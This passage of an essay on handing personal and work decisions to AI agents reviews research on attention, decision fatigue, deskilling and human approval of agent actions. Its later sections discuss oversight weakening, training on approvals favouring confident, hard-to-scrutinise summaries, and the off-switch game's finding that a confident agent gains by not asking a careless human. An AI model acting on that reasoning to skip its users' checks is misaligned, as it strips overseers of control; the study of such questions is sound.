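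Delegating decisions to another person may free one person's time by taking up the other's. Sunstein gives the example of a husband who leaves every decision about the house and the children to his wife, which may be unjust even if they both agreed to it. When Ruth delegates to software, nobody else has to do the thinking she gives up. That is an advantage, since many people have kept their minds free for important matters only because a wife or a secretary dealt with everything else.

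Making people choose can also show them too little respect. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) argues that an institution may be acting paternalistically when it insists on a choice from someone who would rather not make one. An agent that made Ruth approve every brand of bin bag, for the sake of her autonomy, would be overriding her own view of where her attention should go. In *Affording Choice*, a review of the book Sunstein later developed from this argument, Doerfler imagines a world in which companies pick a person's toilet paper, films and dates unless the person overrides them. Most people would probably consider the choice of toilet paper minor, but not the choice of whom to date.

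### What a freed hour has to be worth

Ruth's friend Owen has three children, a job and a house that needs repairs. Suppose he makes 180 small choices a week that take three minutes each, and an agent takes over all of them. That frees nine hours a week. The agent's choices are slightly worse than Owen's and cost him an average of 50 pence each, or £90 a week. He gains only if the freed time is worth more than £10 an hour to him.

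Now suppose that he spends only a quarter of the freed time on important choices and the rest looking at his phone, which we count as worth nothing. The £90 then buys two and a quarter useful hours, so each must be worth more than £40. Counting the rest as worthless is harsh, because a tired father may need to do nothing. If he valued those idle hours at £5 each, the important ones would need to be worth only £25 each.

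The number of choices makes no difference to these thresholds, because it affects the money lost and the time saved equally. What matters is how long each choice takes. If the agent still loses 50 pence a time, the thresholds are:

| Time per choice | Value needed per hour if all the time is useful | If only a quarter is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | £180 | £720 |
| 1 minute | £30 | £120 |
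| 3 minutes | £10 | £40 |
| 10 minutes | £3 | £12 |

On this argument, habits are poor candidates for delegation. Ruth used to pick up the same dishwasher tablets each time in a few seconds, so an agent that buys them saves her almost no attention. A better candidate is a slow decision with little at stake, such as choosing a broadband deal.

Checking the agent's work takes some of the time it saves. If Owen spent a minute checking each choice, he would save six hours instead of nine, and the £10 threshold would rise to £15 unless his checks caught enough mistakes to offset the extra time. The average loss can also hide a serious mistake. An agent that made 179 perfect choices and then lost £90 on the last would cost him the same as one that lost 50 pence every time. But if the £90 were the deposit on a school trip that his daughter then missed, he would mind much more.

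Money isn't a measure of autonomy either. If Owen spent all nine hours on overtime at £15 an hour, he would end the week £45 better off and pass the test easily, without having thought any more about how he wants to live.

### Whether small choices wear people out

People have limited time, so an hour spent comparing broadband deals is an hour they can't spend visiting a care home. A stronger claim is that deciding also tires people, so that forty trivial choices in the morning leave them worse at making an important one in the afternoon. Psychologists call this decision fatigue.

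The best-known evidence of decision fatigue comes from judges, who were much more likely to grant parole to prisoners they saw in the morning or after a food break. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, more than half of them from healthcare. One of the articles analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb when they issued many forecasts in a day.

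The related theory of ego depletion holds that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. The theory looks less secure than it once did. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) report that their earlier analysis of published studies found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Another team then found signs of bias among the small studies, and after correcting for it, found an effect close to zero.

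A later replication, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and didn't find the effect. Dang (2016) objected in a commentary that the task may not have depleted anybody. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to resist the habit, but the replication left out the stage that formed the habit. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) used different procedures with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, and the data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was as large as the researchers had expected. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, maintain that even this test doesn't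 settle the matter.

The laboratory tasks differ greatly from real decisions, so a study of Swedish nurses is more useful here. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 231,076 calls to a medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone. The team published its predictions and methods before it had access to the data. It expected tired nurses to give their own usual rating for that type of call more often, and to rate calls as more urgent out of caution.

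The researchers compared tired and fresh nurses in the early afternoon, when the shifts overlap and the phone system sends each call to a nurse more or less at random. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for about six and a half hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break. On every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

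An earlier batch of calls showed a pattern by time of day that looked like decision fatigue among the nurses, but it may have arisen only because different kinds of patients ring at different hours. Similar differences between cases could explain some of the older findings.

Andersson and colleagues don't rule out a weaker effect, or one that appears only in certain settings. They measured whether the nurses' ratings changed, not whether they were correct, and all the nurses were making the same kind of skilled judgement. The study therefore can't show whether a morning of household choices makes somebody worse at choosing a care home, but the parole judges' decisions aren't good enough evidence that it does.

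The attention argument does not depend on decision fatigue, because choices also take time and some people hate making them. Sunstein has a friend, a behavioural economist, who dislikes deciding where to have lunch so much that he asked Sunstein to do it. Sparing someone a chore they dislike is worthwhile even if it does not improve their judgement later in the day.

### Where the saved time goes

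Nine free hours do little for Owen's autonomy if they fill up with more errands. Data on what people do with the time AI saves are scarce, and the most direct figures come from a workplace. When Anthropic asked its own employees how they used Claude, they reported spending slightly less time on each category of task and producing considerably more. They also said 27% of their work with Claude was tasks that wouldn't otherwise have been done, such as scaling up projects, building nice-to-have dashboards, and exploring ideas that would have taken too long by hand.

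Most of the gain seems to have gone back into work. Some of the new work may have mattered to the people doing it. An engineer who explores an idea of her own has arguably gained some control over her working life, though this is harder to argue for one who builds another dashboard. The figures are employees' own estimates, from a company that sells the product, and they don't cover time at home.

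Ruth spent her freed evenings on extra work. If she chose this because she loves her job or wants the money, the agent helped her live as she wished. But if her employer raised everyone's targets once the staff had agents, her employer got the time she saved by delegating her decisions. She could protect some of that time with another second-order decision, such as a rule that Thursday evenings are for her mother's affairs. She would have to make the rule early, because once extra work fills her Thursdays, she will have to take the evening back from someone who expects her to work.

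### Which decisions people keep

Two large studies give some idea of whether people hand over minor decisions and keep important ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and judged whether the person or Claude had made each one. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

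This looks like the division of labour that the attention argument recommends, but execution decisions aren't always minor. How a program stores customers' passwords is an execution decision, and a bad choice could do more harm than anything in the plan. The study also left out sessions that ran without a person, which are a substantial share of the total, so people probably make a smaller share of the decisions than it found when all coding by agents is counted.

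Agents also relieve some people of much more work than others. Each instruction led Claude to take about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and about twelve when the user seemed to be an expert. Novices' sessions ended in confirmed success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. So the people who can delegate execution most effectively already understand the work, and they could get worse at delegating if years of it erode that understanding.

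The other study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to point the opposite way. It analysed 249,834 conversations with the Claude chatbot from spring 2026. The Stanford team counted a task as consequential if it affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could have a large financial or operational impact, and as high-stakes if a mistake could have severe consequences. Of the conversations that contained a task to carry out, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes. Anthropic (2026) summarised this as "over half of Claude conversations", but about a third of conversations contained no task to carry out, so the share of all conversations was nearer 37%.

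That is still a lot of important work, but people can bring an important task to a machine without letting it make the decisions. The person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked with little or no human input in 18%. That share was highest when people wanted a set of slides (59%) and only 5% when they wanted personal medical guidance. People were also more attentive when the stakes were higher. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of people who used Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%.

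The two studies are therefore compatible. In both, people mostly decided what they wanted and left much of the production to the machine, even when the work was important. In the Stanford data, however, people substantially reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones, where more of them asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most. Another possible explanation is that people sensibly want to understand something like a contract before they change its wording.

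Both studies depend on a model's reading of the conversations. The Stanford team tested each of its questions on ten public conversations, and the model's first answers agreed with the researchers' only 56% of the time. The team reworded the questions until the model got all ten right, which shows that the wording suited those ten. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions in its research programme worked well on public conversations but produced misleading categories on real ones. Neither study followed participants after the session, so neither can show whether participants used the saved attention well.

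### Sorting the minor from the important

Somebody has to decide which choices are minor. Sunstein notes that deciding whether to delegate, and to whom, can take so much effort that delegating isn't worth it. Ruth uses up the attention she hoped to save if she sorts every decision herself, but if the agent sorts them, it controls which ones reach her, much as it controls which insurers she sees.

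A general rule would take less effort than sorting case by case. The Stanford team rated tasks by whether they could be undone, who would see the result and how much harm a mistake could do, and Ruth's agent could use the same criteria. It would act alone on anything private and reversible that could do little harm, and ask her about everything else. This would work well for bin bags but less well for dinner invitations from Owen, because each refusal does little harm and can be reversed, even if a run of them ends the friendship. Ruth might not do better by relying on her own sense of what is minor, given how many people in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues wanted to hand over all their communication.

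Small choices can also make up something important. Owen's 180 choices include what his children have for tea, which book he reads them and whether they go to the park or the library on Sunday. If an agent made all of these so that he could think harder about which school to send them to, he would play a much smaller part in bringing them up. The three minutes he spends choosing a book may be among the better minutes of his day, but under the attention argument they are a drain on his attention.

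Sunstein says that a parent who leaves a child's alcohol problem to the other parent may be abdicating a responsibility as well as treating the other parent unfairly. Handing the problem to software would remove the unfairness, but it would still be an abdication.

Owen can avoid much of this by sorting his choices by area of life instead of by size. If 60 of the 180 concern his children and he keeps them all, the agent frees six hours a week and loses him £60, so the threshold is still £10 an hour. He gives up three hours of free time to stay involved in the part of his life he cares about most.

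He may not know in advance which areas those are. When people can't foresee a decision's consequences, Sunstein recommends small, reversible steps. Ruth could let the agent handle her email for a month and then check which friends she hadn't seen. A month is probably too short to show that a friendship has cooled, but she would see whose invitations the agent had been turning down.

### Relief from tragic choices

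According to the attention argument, delegating less important decisions to machines would free people to make the important ones. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that machines should also take over some of the most important decisions, because making them burdens people.

Danaher calls a choice tragic if it involves moral obligations that the person can't reconcile, so any decision leaves one unmet. For example, a doctor has two dying patients and time to save only one. Even if she chooses well, she has failed someone she had a duty to help. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief, because the obligation that loses doesn't go away. A man who thinks he married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns the date was a Saturday. But if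 he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and goes to Aruba, he may still want to be in New York. The lasting obligation distinguishes tragic choices from choices between options on a par, such as two good careers, where neither option need wrong anyone.

Danaher describes several ways people cope with tragic choices. They can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which is a comforting but false belief. They can accept responsibility, which builds character but exposes them to guilt and often to unfair blame. Or they can get someone else to decide, which moves the distress to that person. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to.

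A present-day machine almost certainly feels no distress, so delegating to it could remove the burden instead of moving it. But delegating may also leave nobody responsible for the result. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and most who write about it want to close it. Danaher thinks that in tragic cases the relief comes from the gap. If everyone still blames the doctor for whatever the machine decides, she has gained very little.

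The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation can have this effect. In a version of his example, hospital managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, and something goes wrong. They would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, so it's hard to see why delegating the decision should relieve them of responsibility. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when every possible division would wrong somebody. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field have acted sensibly, whatever the arbitrator decides. Danaher adds that people shouldn't be blamed so much for tragic choices in the first place.

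This is a good reason not to punish the managers, but a patient who loses her treatment may want to know why and to have someone reconsider the decision. Danaher suggests that insurance funds could compensate people for serious unexpected harm. This would help her financially, but it would not give her an explanation or get the decision reconsidered.

Danaher also accepts that machines can make tragic choices harder to ignore. Courts in several American states used a program called COMPAS to score how likely defendants were to reoffend, and the dispute about its treatment of black defendants showed that no system can satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. The designers of such a system may have to choose explicitly between standards, whereas a judge could leave the compromise vague. Danaher replies that designers could sometimes leave it vague too, by building systems that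 don't reveal how they weigh competing values.

That may be tolerable for a private dilemma but is much harder to defend for a hospital or a court. Slater's condition for authorising an AI system's policies was that people could learn the reasons for them. Hidden trade-offs would also make it easier for organisations to pass off convenient decisions as tragic ones. Danaher discusses the charge that Facebook did something like this when it blamed the complexity of its advertising system for antisemitic adverts it had profited from. He wants organisations to show openly, before delegating a choice, that it really is tragic. Outsiders would struggle to check this if they couldn't see what the system was trading off.

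Ruth's tragic choice is about her mother, who wants to stay at home. Ruth can't look after her there without giving up her job. If the agent decided, Ruth might feel less guilty, but her mother would learn that a program had sent her to a care home and that her daughter had preferred not to make the decision. On Scanlon's account, a choice like this expresses something to the person it affects, and delegating it would express the wrong thing even if the care home were the right answer.

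Danaher's argument suits a triage ward better, because the doctor and patients are usually strangers and the doctor may face the same dilemma every night. He limits it to reliable systems and to some tragic choices, partly because he thinks people who always delegate such choices may never develop moral judgement. Someone who accepted both his argument and the attention argument without limits would delegate the trivial decisions and the most painful ones, and would get little practice at either.

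## What happens to the ability to decide

People get better at making decisions with practice and worse when they stop. Engineers encountered this problem in control rooms long before software agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described industrial plants where an automatic system ran the process and a human operator watched it, ready to take over if something went wrong.

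Designers automated the parts of the job they understood and left the operator the rest, including the rare and difficult faults. The easy parts, now automated, had given the operator practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After enough time spent only watching, the experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner. She also takes over when something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual at a time when she has less. She may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction.

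Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge argued that people come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, and that classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Many automated plants of the time still had operators who had once run them by hand, but the next generation would not have that experience.

Ruth could lose her ability to manage her mother's appointments in much the same way. When she made the bookings herself, she learned which receptionist could find an earlier slot, and that a morning scan left her mother worn out for the day. Once the agent took over, she stopped practising. She also stopped hearing how the bookings turned out, because the agent dealt with the cancellations and complaints. Meanwhile, clinics moved and rules changed, so what she remembered became less useful. By the third year, taking the job back would mean relearning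 it, and she had less reason to try because the agent was so much better at it than she was.

This complicates the argument from better decisions. In the earlier example, Ruth answered 70 of 100 questions correctly and the machine 85, so the machine was right in about 71% of their disagreements. If lack of practice brought her down to 60, and their errors were still independent, it would be right in 79% of them. The case for deferring would be stronger even though the machine hadn't improved. Raz's test compares the machine with the person as she is now, so it leaves out that delegating made her worse.

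### Which losses matter

Losing a skill doesn't always reduce autonomy. Ruth may forget which shop sells the cheapest bin bags, but she no longer needs to know, and she delegated partly so that she wouldn't have to think about it. The loss would matter only if the agent stopped working or its maker raised the price, and even then she could relearn the skill in an afternoon.

It is more serious if she can no longer recognise a bad insurance policy. She can still reject the agent's choice, so she keeps her sovereignty, but she has no good basis for rejecting it and so loses some of her agency.

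The worst loss would be her ability to form her own aims, such as working out what she wants from her evenings or what she owes her mother. Losing it would directly reduce her autonomy, no matter how good she remained at choosing insurance.

Discussions of "deskilling" often don't distinguish between these losses. Most experiments measure how well people do a task after the machine is taken away, which is mainly evidence about whether they could supervise it or take over from it.

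### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors perform without AI once they have got used to it. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a system that marked suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

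Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. If AI caused the whole difference, about 60 more patients in every thousand left with an adenoma that doctors would previously have found. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. Those patients were slightly younger, though the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier rates had been high by chance.

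Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. The doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, they had lost a habit of attention, which might come back faster than a skill would.

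*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in this study. Other results are more reassuring. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, some done with AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in their unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. The study wasn't randomised, so the first group might have improved faster without AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss, and calls the research so far inconsistent.

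### Learning with the answer on hand

The randomised evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then sat a closed-book exam on similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some with a chatbot built on GPT-4, and some with a "tutor" version that had the teachers' solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

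The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower in the exam than students who had only used books. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made almost no difference to exam scores. Students with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam, and those with the chatbot didn't think they had learned less. Ruth might not notice her own decline either.

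Students' most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked it the same question, it was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues concluded that these mistakes were a smaller problem than students getting answers without doing the work that would have taught them the method.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, research done through an Anthropic fellowship, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with a code library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

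Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested the skills people need to check a machine's code. They left out questions on writing code, since a developer can easily look up the syntax. The largest gap between developers with and without AI was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they had more practice.

Scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Four developers who had it do everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

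A larger set of trials found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three problems and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had dropped anyone who did very badly in the practice stage, which people with AI could pass by copying, so weaker participants probably stayed in the AI group. A second experiment, which tested everyone beforehand, found a smaller gap of 71% to 77%.

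Liu and colleagues think AI also makes people give up sooner. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the others skipped 11%. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants got the same pay whatever they answered, so some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed to lose the assistant. The AI group had missed out on practice, or perhaps lost patience, since people don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour.

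One experiment points the other way. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI did better on a test without it by 0.25 standard deviations, and were still 0.27 ahead a week later. (They also broke the rules more often during the test, which may have helped some of them the first time.)

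| People and task | Earlier help | Unaided score without that help | Unaided score after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| School students, maths | Chatbot that gives answers | 32% | 27% |
| School students, maths | Tutor that gives hints | 32% | 32% |
| Developers, new code library | Assistant that can write the code | 67% | 50% |
| Adults, fractions (second experiment) | Assistant that gives answers | 77% | 71% |
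| Undergraduates, new topic | Any AI they liked | 56% | 63% |

The undergraduates mostly used AI to learn. Of those allowed to use it, 44% asked it to explain difficult ideas and only 16% had it draft text, and the group spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching. This encouraging result is therefore the least relevant to delegation, since Ruth asks her agent to buy insurance rather than explain it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because the user doesn't even have to think of a question.

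Evidence about longer periods is much weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Most users who showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but those on the rosters of two elite contests did not. These contests may select people who practise alongside AI instead of letting it practise for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled trials can measure learning, but only in small groups. Companies have records of millions of users but can't see what those users could do without AI.

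### People who supervise agents

Bainbridge's operators had a control room designed for watching, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make their users into overseers without giving them what the job requires. It also argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that doing the job makes users worse at it.

A person using an agent must judge each step it proposes and foresee what could go wrong, while also pursuing their own goal. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. People get tired and begin to approve without looking closely. (The next section covers how often they let bad actions through.) They also get less practice at looking for evidence and working through problems, and over time they know less about the work they are supposed to check.

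Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. A tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training on approvals favours agents that write such summaries, even if nobody intends it. These summaries are also harder to scrutinise. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop, and it is still a hypothesis.

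Some data fit the early part of the story. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January. When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or program, users gave it more detailed instructions but less often questioned its reasoning (by 3.1 percentage points) or pointed out missing context (by 5.2 points). These differences are small, and people may have checked the work elsewhere, for example by running the program. They are also differences between conversations, so they can't show that anyone's judgement got worse over time.

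The most obvious objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is still running. They also doubt that better explanations and logs will be enough, because people need attention and skill to use them. They seem right about logs, but their reply about adaptation is weaker, because people may be able to learn to cope with agents even though agents differ from search engines.

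The slogan is also misleading about the cause, because delegation erodes skill with or without oversight. The students and developers in the trials lost practice because AI did the task, not because they supervised the AI. If Ruth stopped checking her agent, she would probably lose her knowledge of insurance even faster. The evidence better supports the claim that approving an agent's work doesn't give people enough practice to stay good at judging it.

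### Whether people could lose the ability to form aims

None of these trials measured whether people became worse at working out what they want, but the mechanism could plausibly apply there too. Suppose Ruth once turned down an invitation from Owen because she wanted an evening to herself, then spent it wishing she had gone. Her regret taught her something about how much the friendship mattered to her. When the agent declines for her, she may never know about the invitation, so she can't learn from regretting the choice. If Chang is right that people partly create their reasons by committing to an option, an agent that makes such choices without telling them also gives them fewer chances to create those reasons.

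On the other hand, people form aims in every part of life, so delegating grocery shopping is unlikely to deprive them of practice. Instructing an agent can even give them practice, as it seems to have done for the woman in the Singapore workshops who found words for her feelings.

The closest evidence still comes from the biased writing assistant that shifted people's opinions and the romantic messages that some Claude users later disowned. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Claude study to argue that people can be happy with exchanges that weaken their independence. But people can be influenced, or rely on a machine for one message, without losing the capacity to decide. To show such a loss, researchers would have to follow people who delegate personal decisions for a long time and then see how well they make such decisions alone. The drop in persistence that Liu and colleagues found is at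 most a hint, because working on fractions is very different from deciding how to live.

### Keeping the ability in use

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or to have them practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. Operators at one plant apparently took manual control on their own initiative, and managers had to be present during the night shift to prevent it. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

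Mitchell and colleagues likewise propose that people regularly do their work without AI. This needn't take Ruth long. If she took back one in ten of the 180 decisions she delegates each month, at three minutes each, she would spend 54 minutes a month on them. Under the same rule, she would choose her own home insurance once a decade, which is useless as practice. For a decision this rare, she would do better to work through the renewal herself every year or two, although she was probably never very good at it.

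It isn't clear how much unaided practice is enough. The Polish doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. The doctors in Okumura's study also worked with and without AI, and the better ones kept improving. If the Polish result reflects a real decline caused by inattention, more practice of the same kind might not have prevented it.

People may also cheat. In their first pilot study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%, so they switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Those participants were paid workers with a task to finish. Someone who wants to keep a skill has a better reason to follow the rule, but Ruth will also be tempted when the renewal is due at midnight.

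Mitchell and colleagues also propose having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This should stop them from settling on its answer because they saw it first. It also restores some of the missing feedback, because people who have written down an answer can see where the machine's differs and find out which was right. The Singapore workshops used this order, so the researchers could tell that nine decisions changed after people read the agent's reasons. That shows the method can reveal a machine's influence, but not that it preserves skill. Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested it, and they note early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

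Someone who decides before seeing the machine's answer has already done most of the work that delegation was supposed to save. Deciding first makes sense for a doctor reading a scan, or for Ruth comparing care homes, but not for 180 small choices a month.

Giving hints instead of answers has better experimental support, because the tutor in the Turkish school prevented nearly all the loss that the ordinary chatbot caused. But teachers had to write solutions and list common mistakes for every problem, and students still learned no more than they did from their books. Hints are also a remedy for people who are trying to learn. If an agent had given Ruth hints about how to renew her insurance, she would have had to do the job herself.

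Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person catches them. A missed error could trigger a break or retraining. Bainbridge had considered something similar and warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if designers artificially increase its failures. Planting only a few errors, telling the person that some will be planted, and correcting them straight afterwards might avoid this, though an employer could easily use the results to measure performance.

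All of this is easier for an organisation than for a household. A hospital can schedule days without AI and check detection rates, and it has a reason to pay for them. Ruth would have to arrange her own practice, and the company that sells her the agent earns nothing when she does the renewal herself. Bainbridge thought the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. By the same reasoning, Ruth will get the least practice at the tasks her agent does best.

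## Approving each decision before it takes effect

Ruth's agent can't renew her home insurance until she approves the policy it has chosen. It sends a message to her phone with the insurer, the price, a line about the cover, and two buttons marked "approve" and "refuse". This per-decision check, level 5 on the ten-level scale, gives her the final say over every policy, but she spends only a few seconds on each message, often while doing something else.

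### What a check is worth

A check helps when the person stops a bad proposal and does harm when they stop a good one, and it takes their time either way. Suppose a proposal from Ruth's agent is bad with probability *p*. She loses *L* if a bad proposal goes ahead and gains *G* if a good one does. She refuses bad proposals at rate *c* and good ones at rate *f*, and each check takes attention worth *k* to her.

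Without the check, an average proposal is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. With it, she benefits only from the good proposals she approves and pays only for the bad ones she misses, so the average is (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*G* − *p*(1 − *c*)*L* − *k*. The difference between the two is the value of the check:

*pcL* − (1 − *p*)*fG* − *k*

Suppose one proposal in ten is bad, a bad one costs £40 and a good one is worth £10. A checker who refuses every bad proposal and no good ones adds an average of £4 per proposal, before counting the cost of their time. Someone who refuses 13.6% of the bad ones and 3% of the good ones adds only about 27 pence. If Ruth's time is worth £10 an hour, 27 pence pays for about a minute and a half of it, so checking is still worthwhile if she does it quickly.

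Refusing proposals at random is worse than not checking them. If Ruth refused 3% of proposals without reading any, she would lose 15 pence per proposal, because most of the proposals she refused would be good. With these figures, the check helps only if she refuses bad proposals at more than 2.25 times the rate at which she refuses good ones.

The check also becomes less useful as the agent improves. If only one proposal in a hundred were bad, the person who catches 13.6% of them would lose about 24 pence per proposal, even if attention cost nothing. But if each of those rare bad proposals cost £4,000, the same person would add more than £5. (All of this assumes that Ruth loses the whole benefit of a good proposal when she refuses it. If the agent finds another way to do the job, she loses less.)

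Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved a more general result about the perfect checker in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected loss the human prevents and the expected benefit she lets through. In Ruth's case these are £4 and £9, so the gain is £4, which matches the formula.

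The result changes when the human makes mistakes. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the less reliable the human's decisions are, the more uncertain the robot must be about what she wants for waiting to give better results. So if Ruth's agent were nearly certain what she wanted, and she approved and refused carelessly, it would get better results by not asking her.

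That conclusion is uncomfortable because it takes away Ruth's final say on the grounds that she uses it badly. The game and the formula include only results. If deciding also has value in itself, as Scanlon thinks, that value has to be added. It could justify a check on the choice of a care home even if the formula puts that check at zero, though it would hardly justify a check on the choice of bin bags.

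### How often people stop a bad proposal

The catch rate of 13.6% comes from a test of people approving commands from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This isn't necessarily careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. (The 3% for good proposals in the example is the rate at which users refuse requests, assuming that nearly all the requests are good.)

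To find out how people respond to a harmful command, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

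Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. At a 5% refusal rate, if false refusals stayed the same, the check in Ruth's example would lose 7 pence per proposal, before counting the attention it takes. But each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

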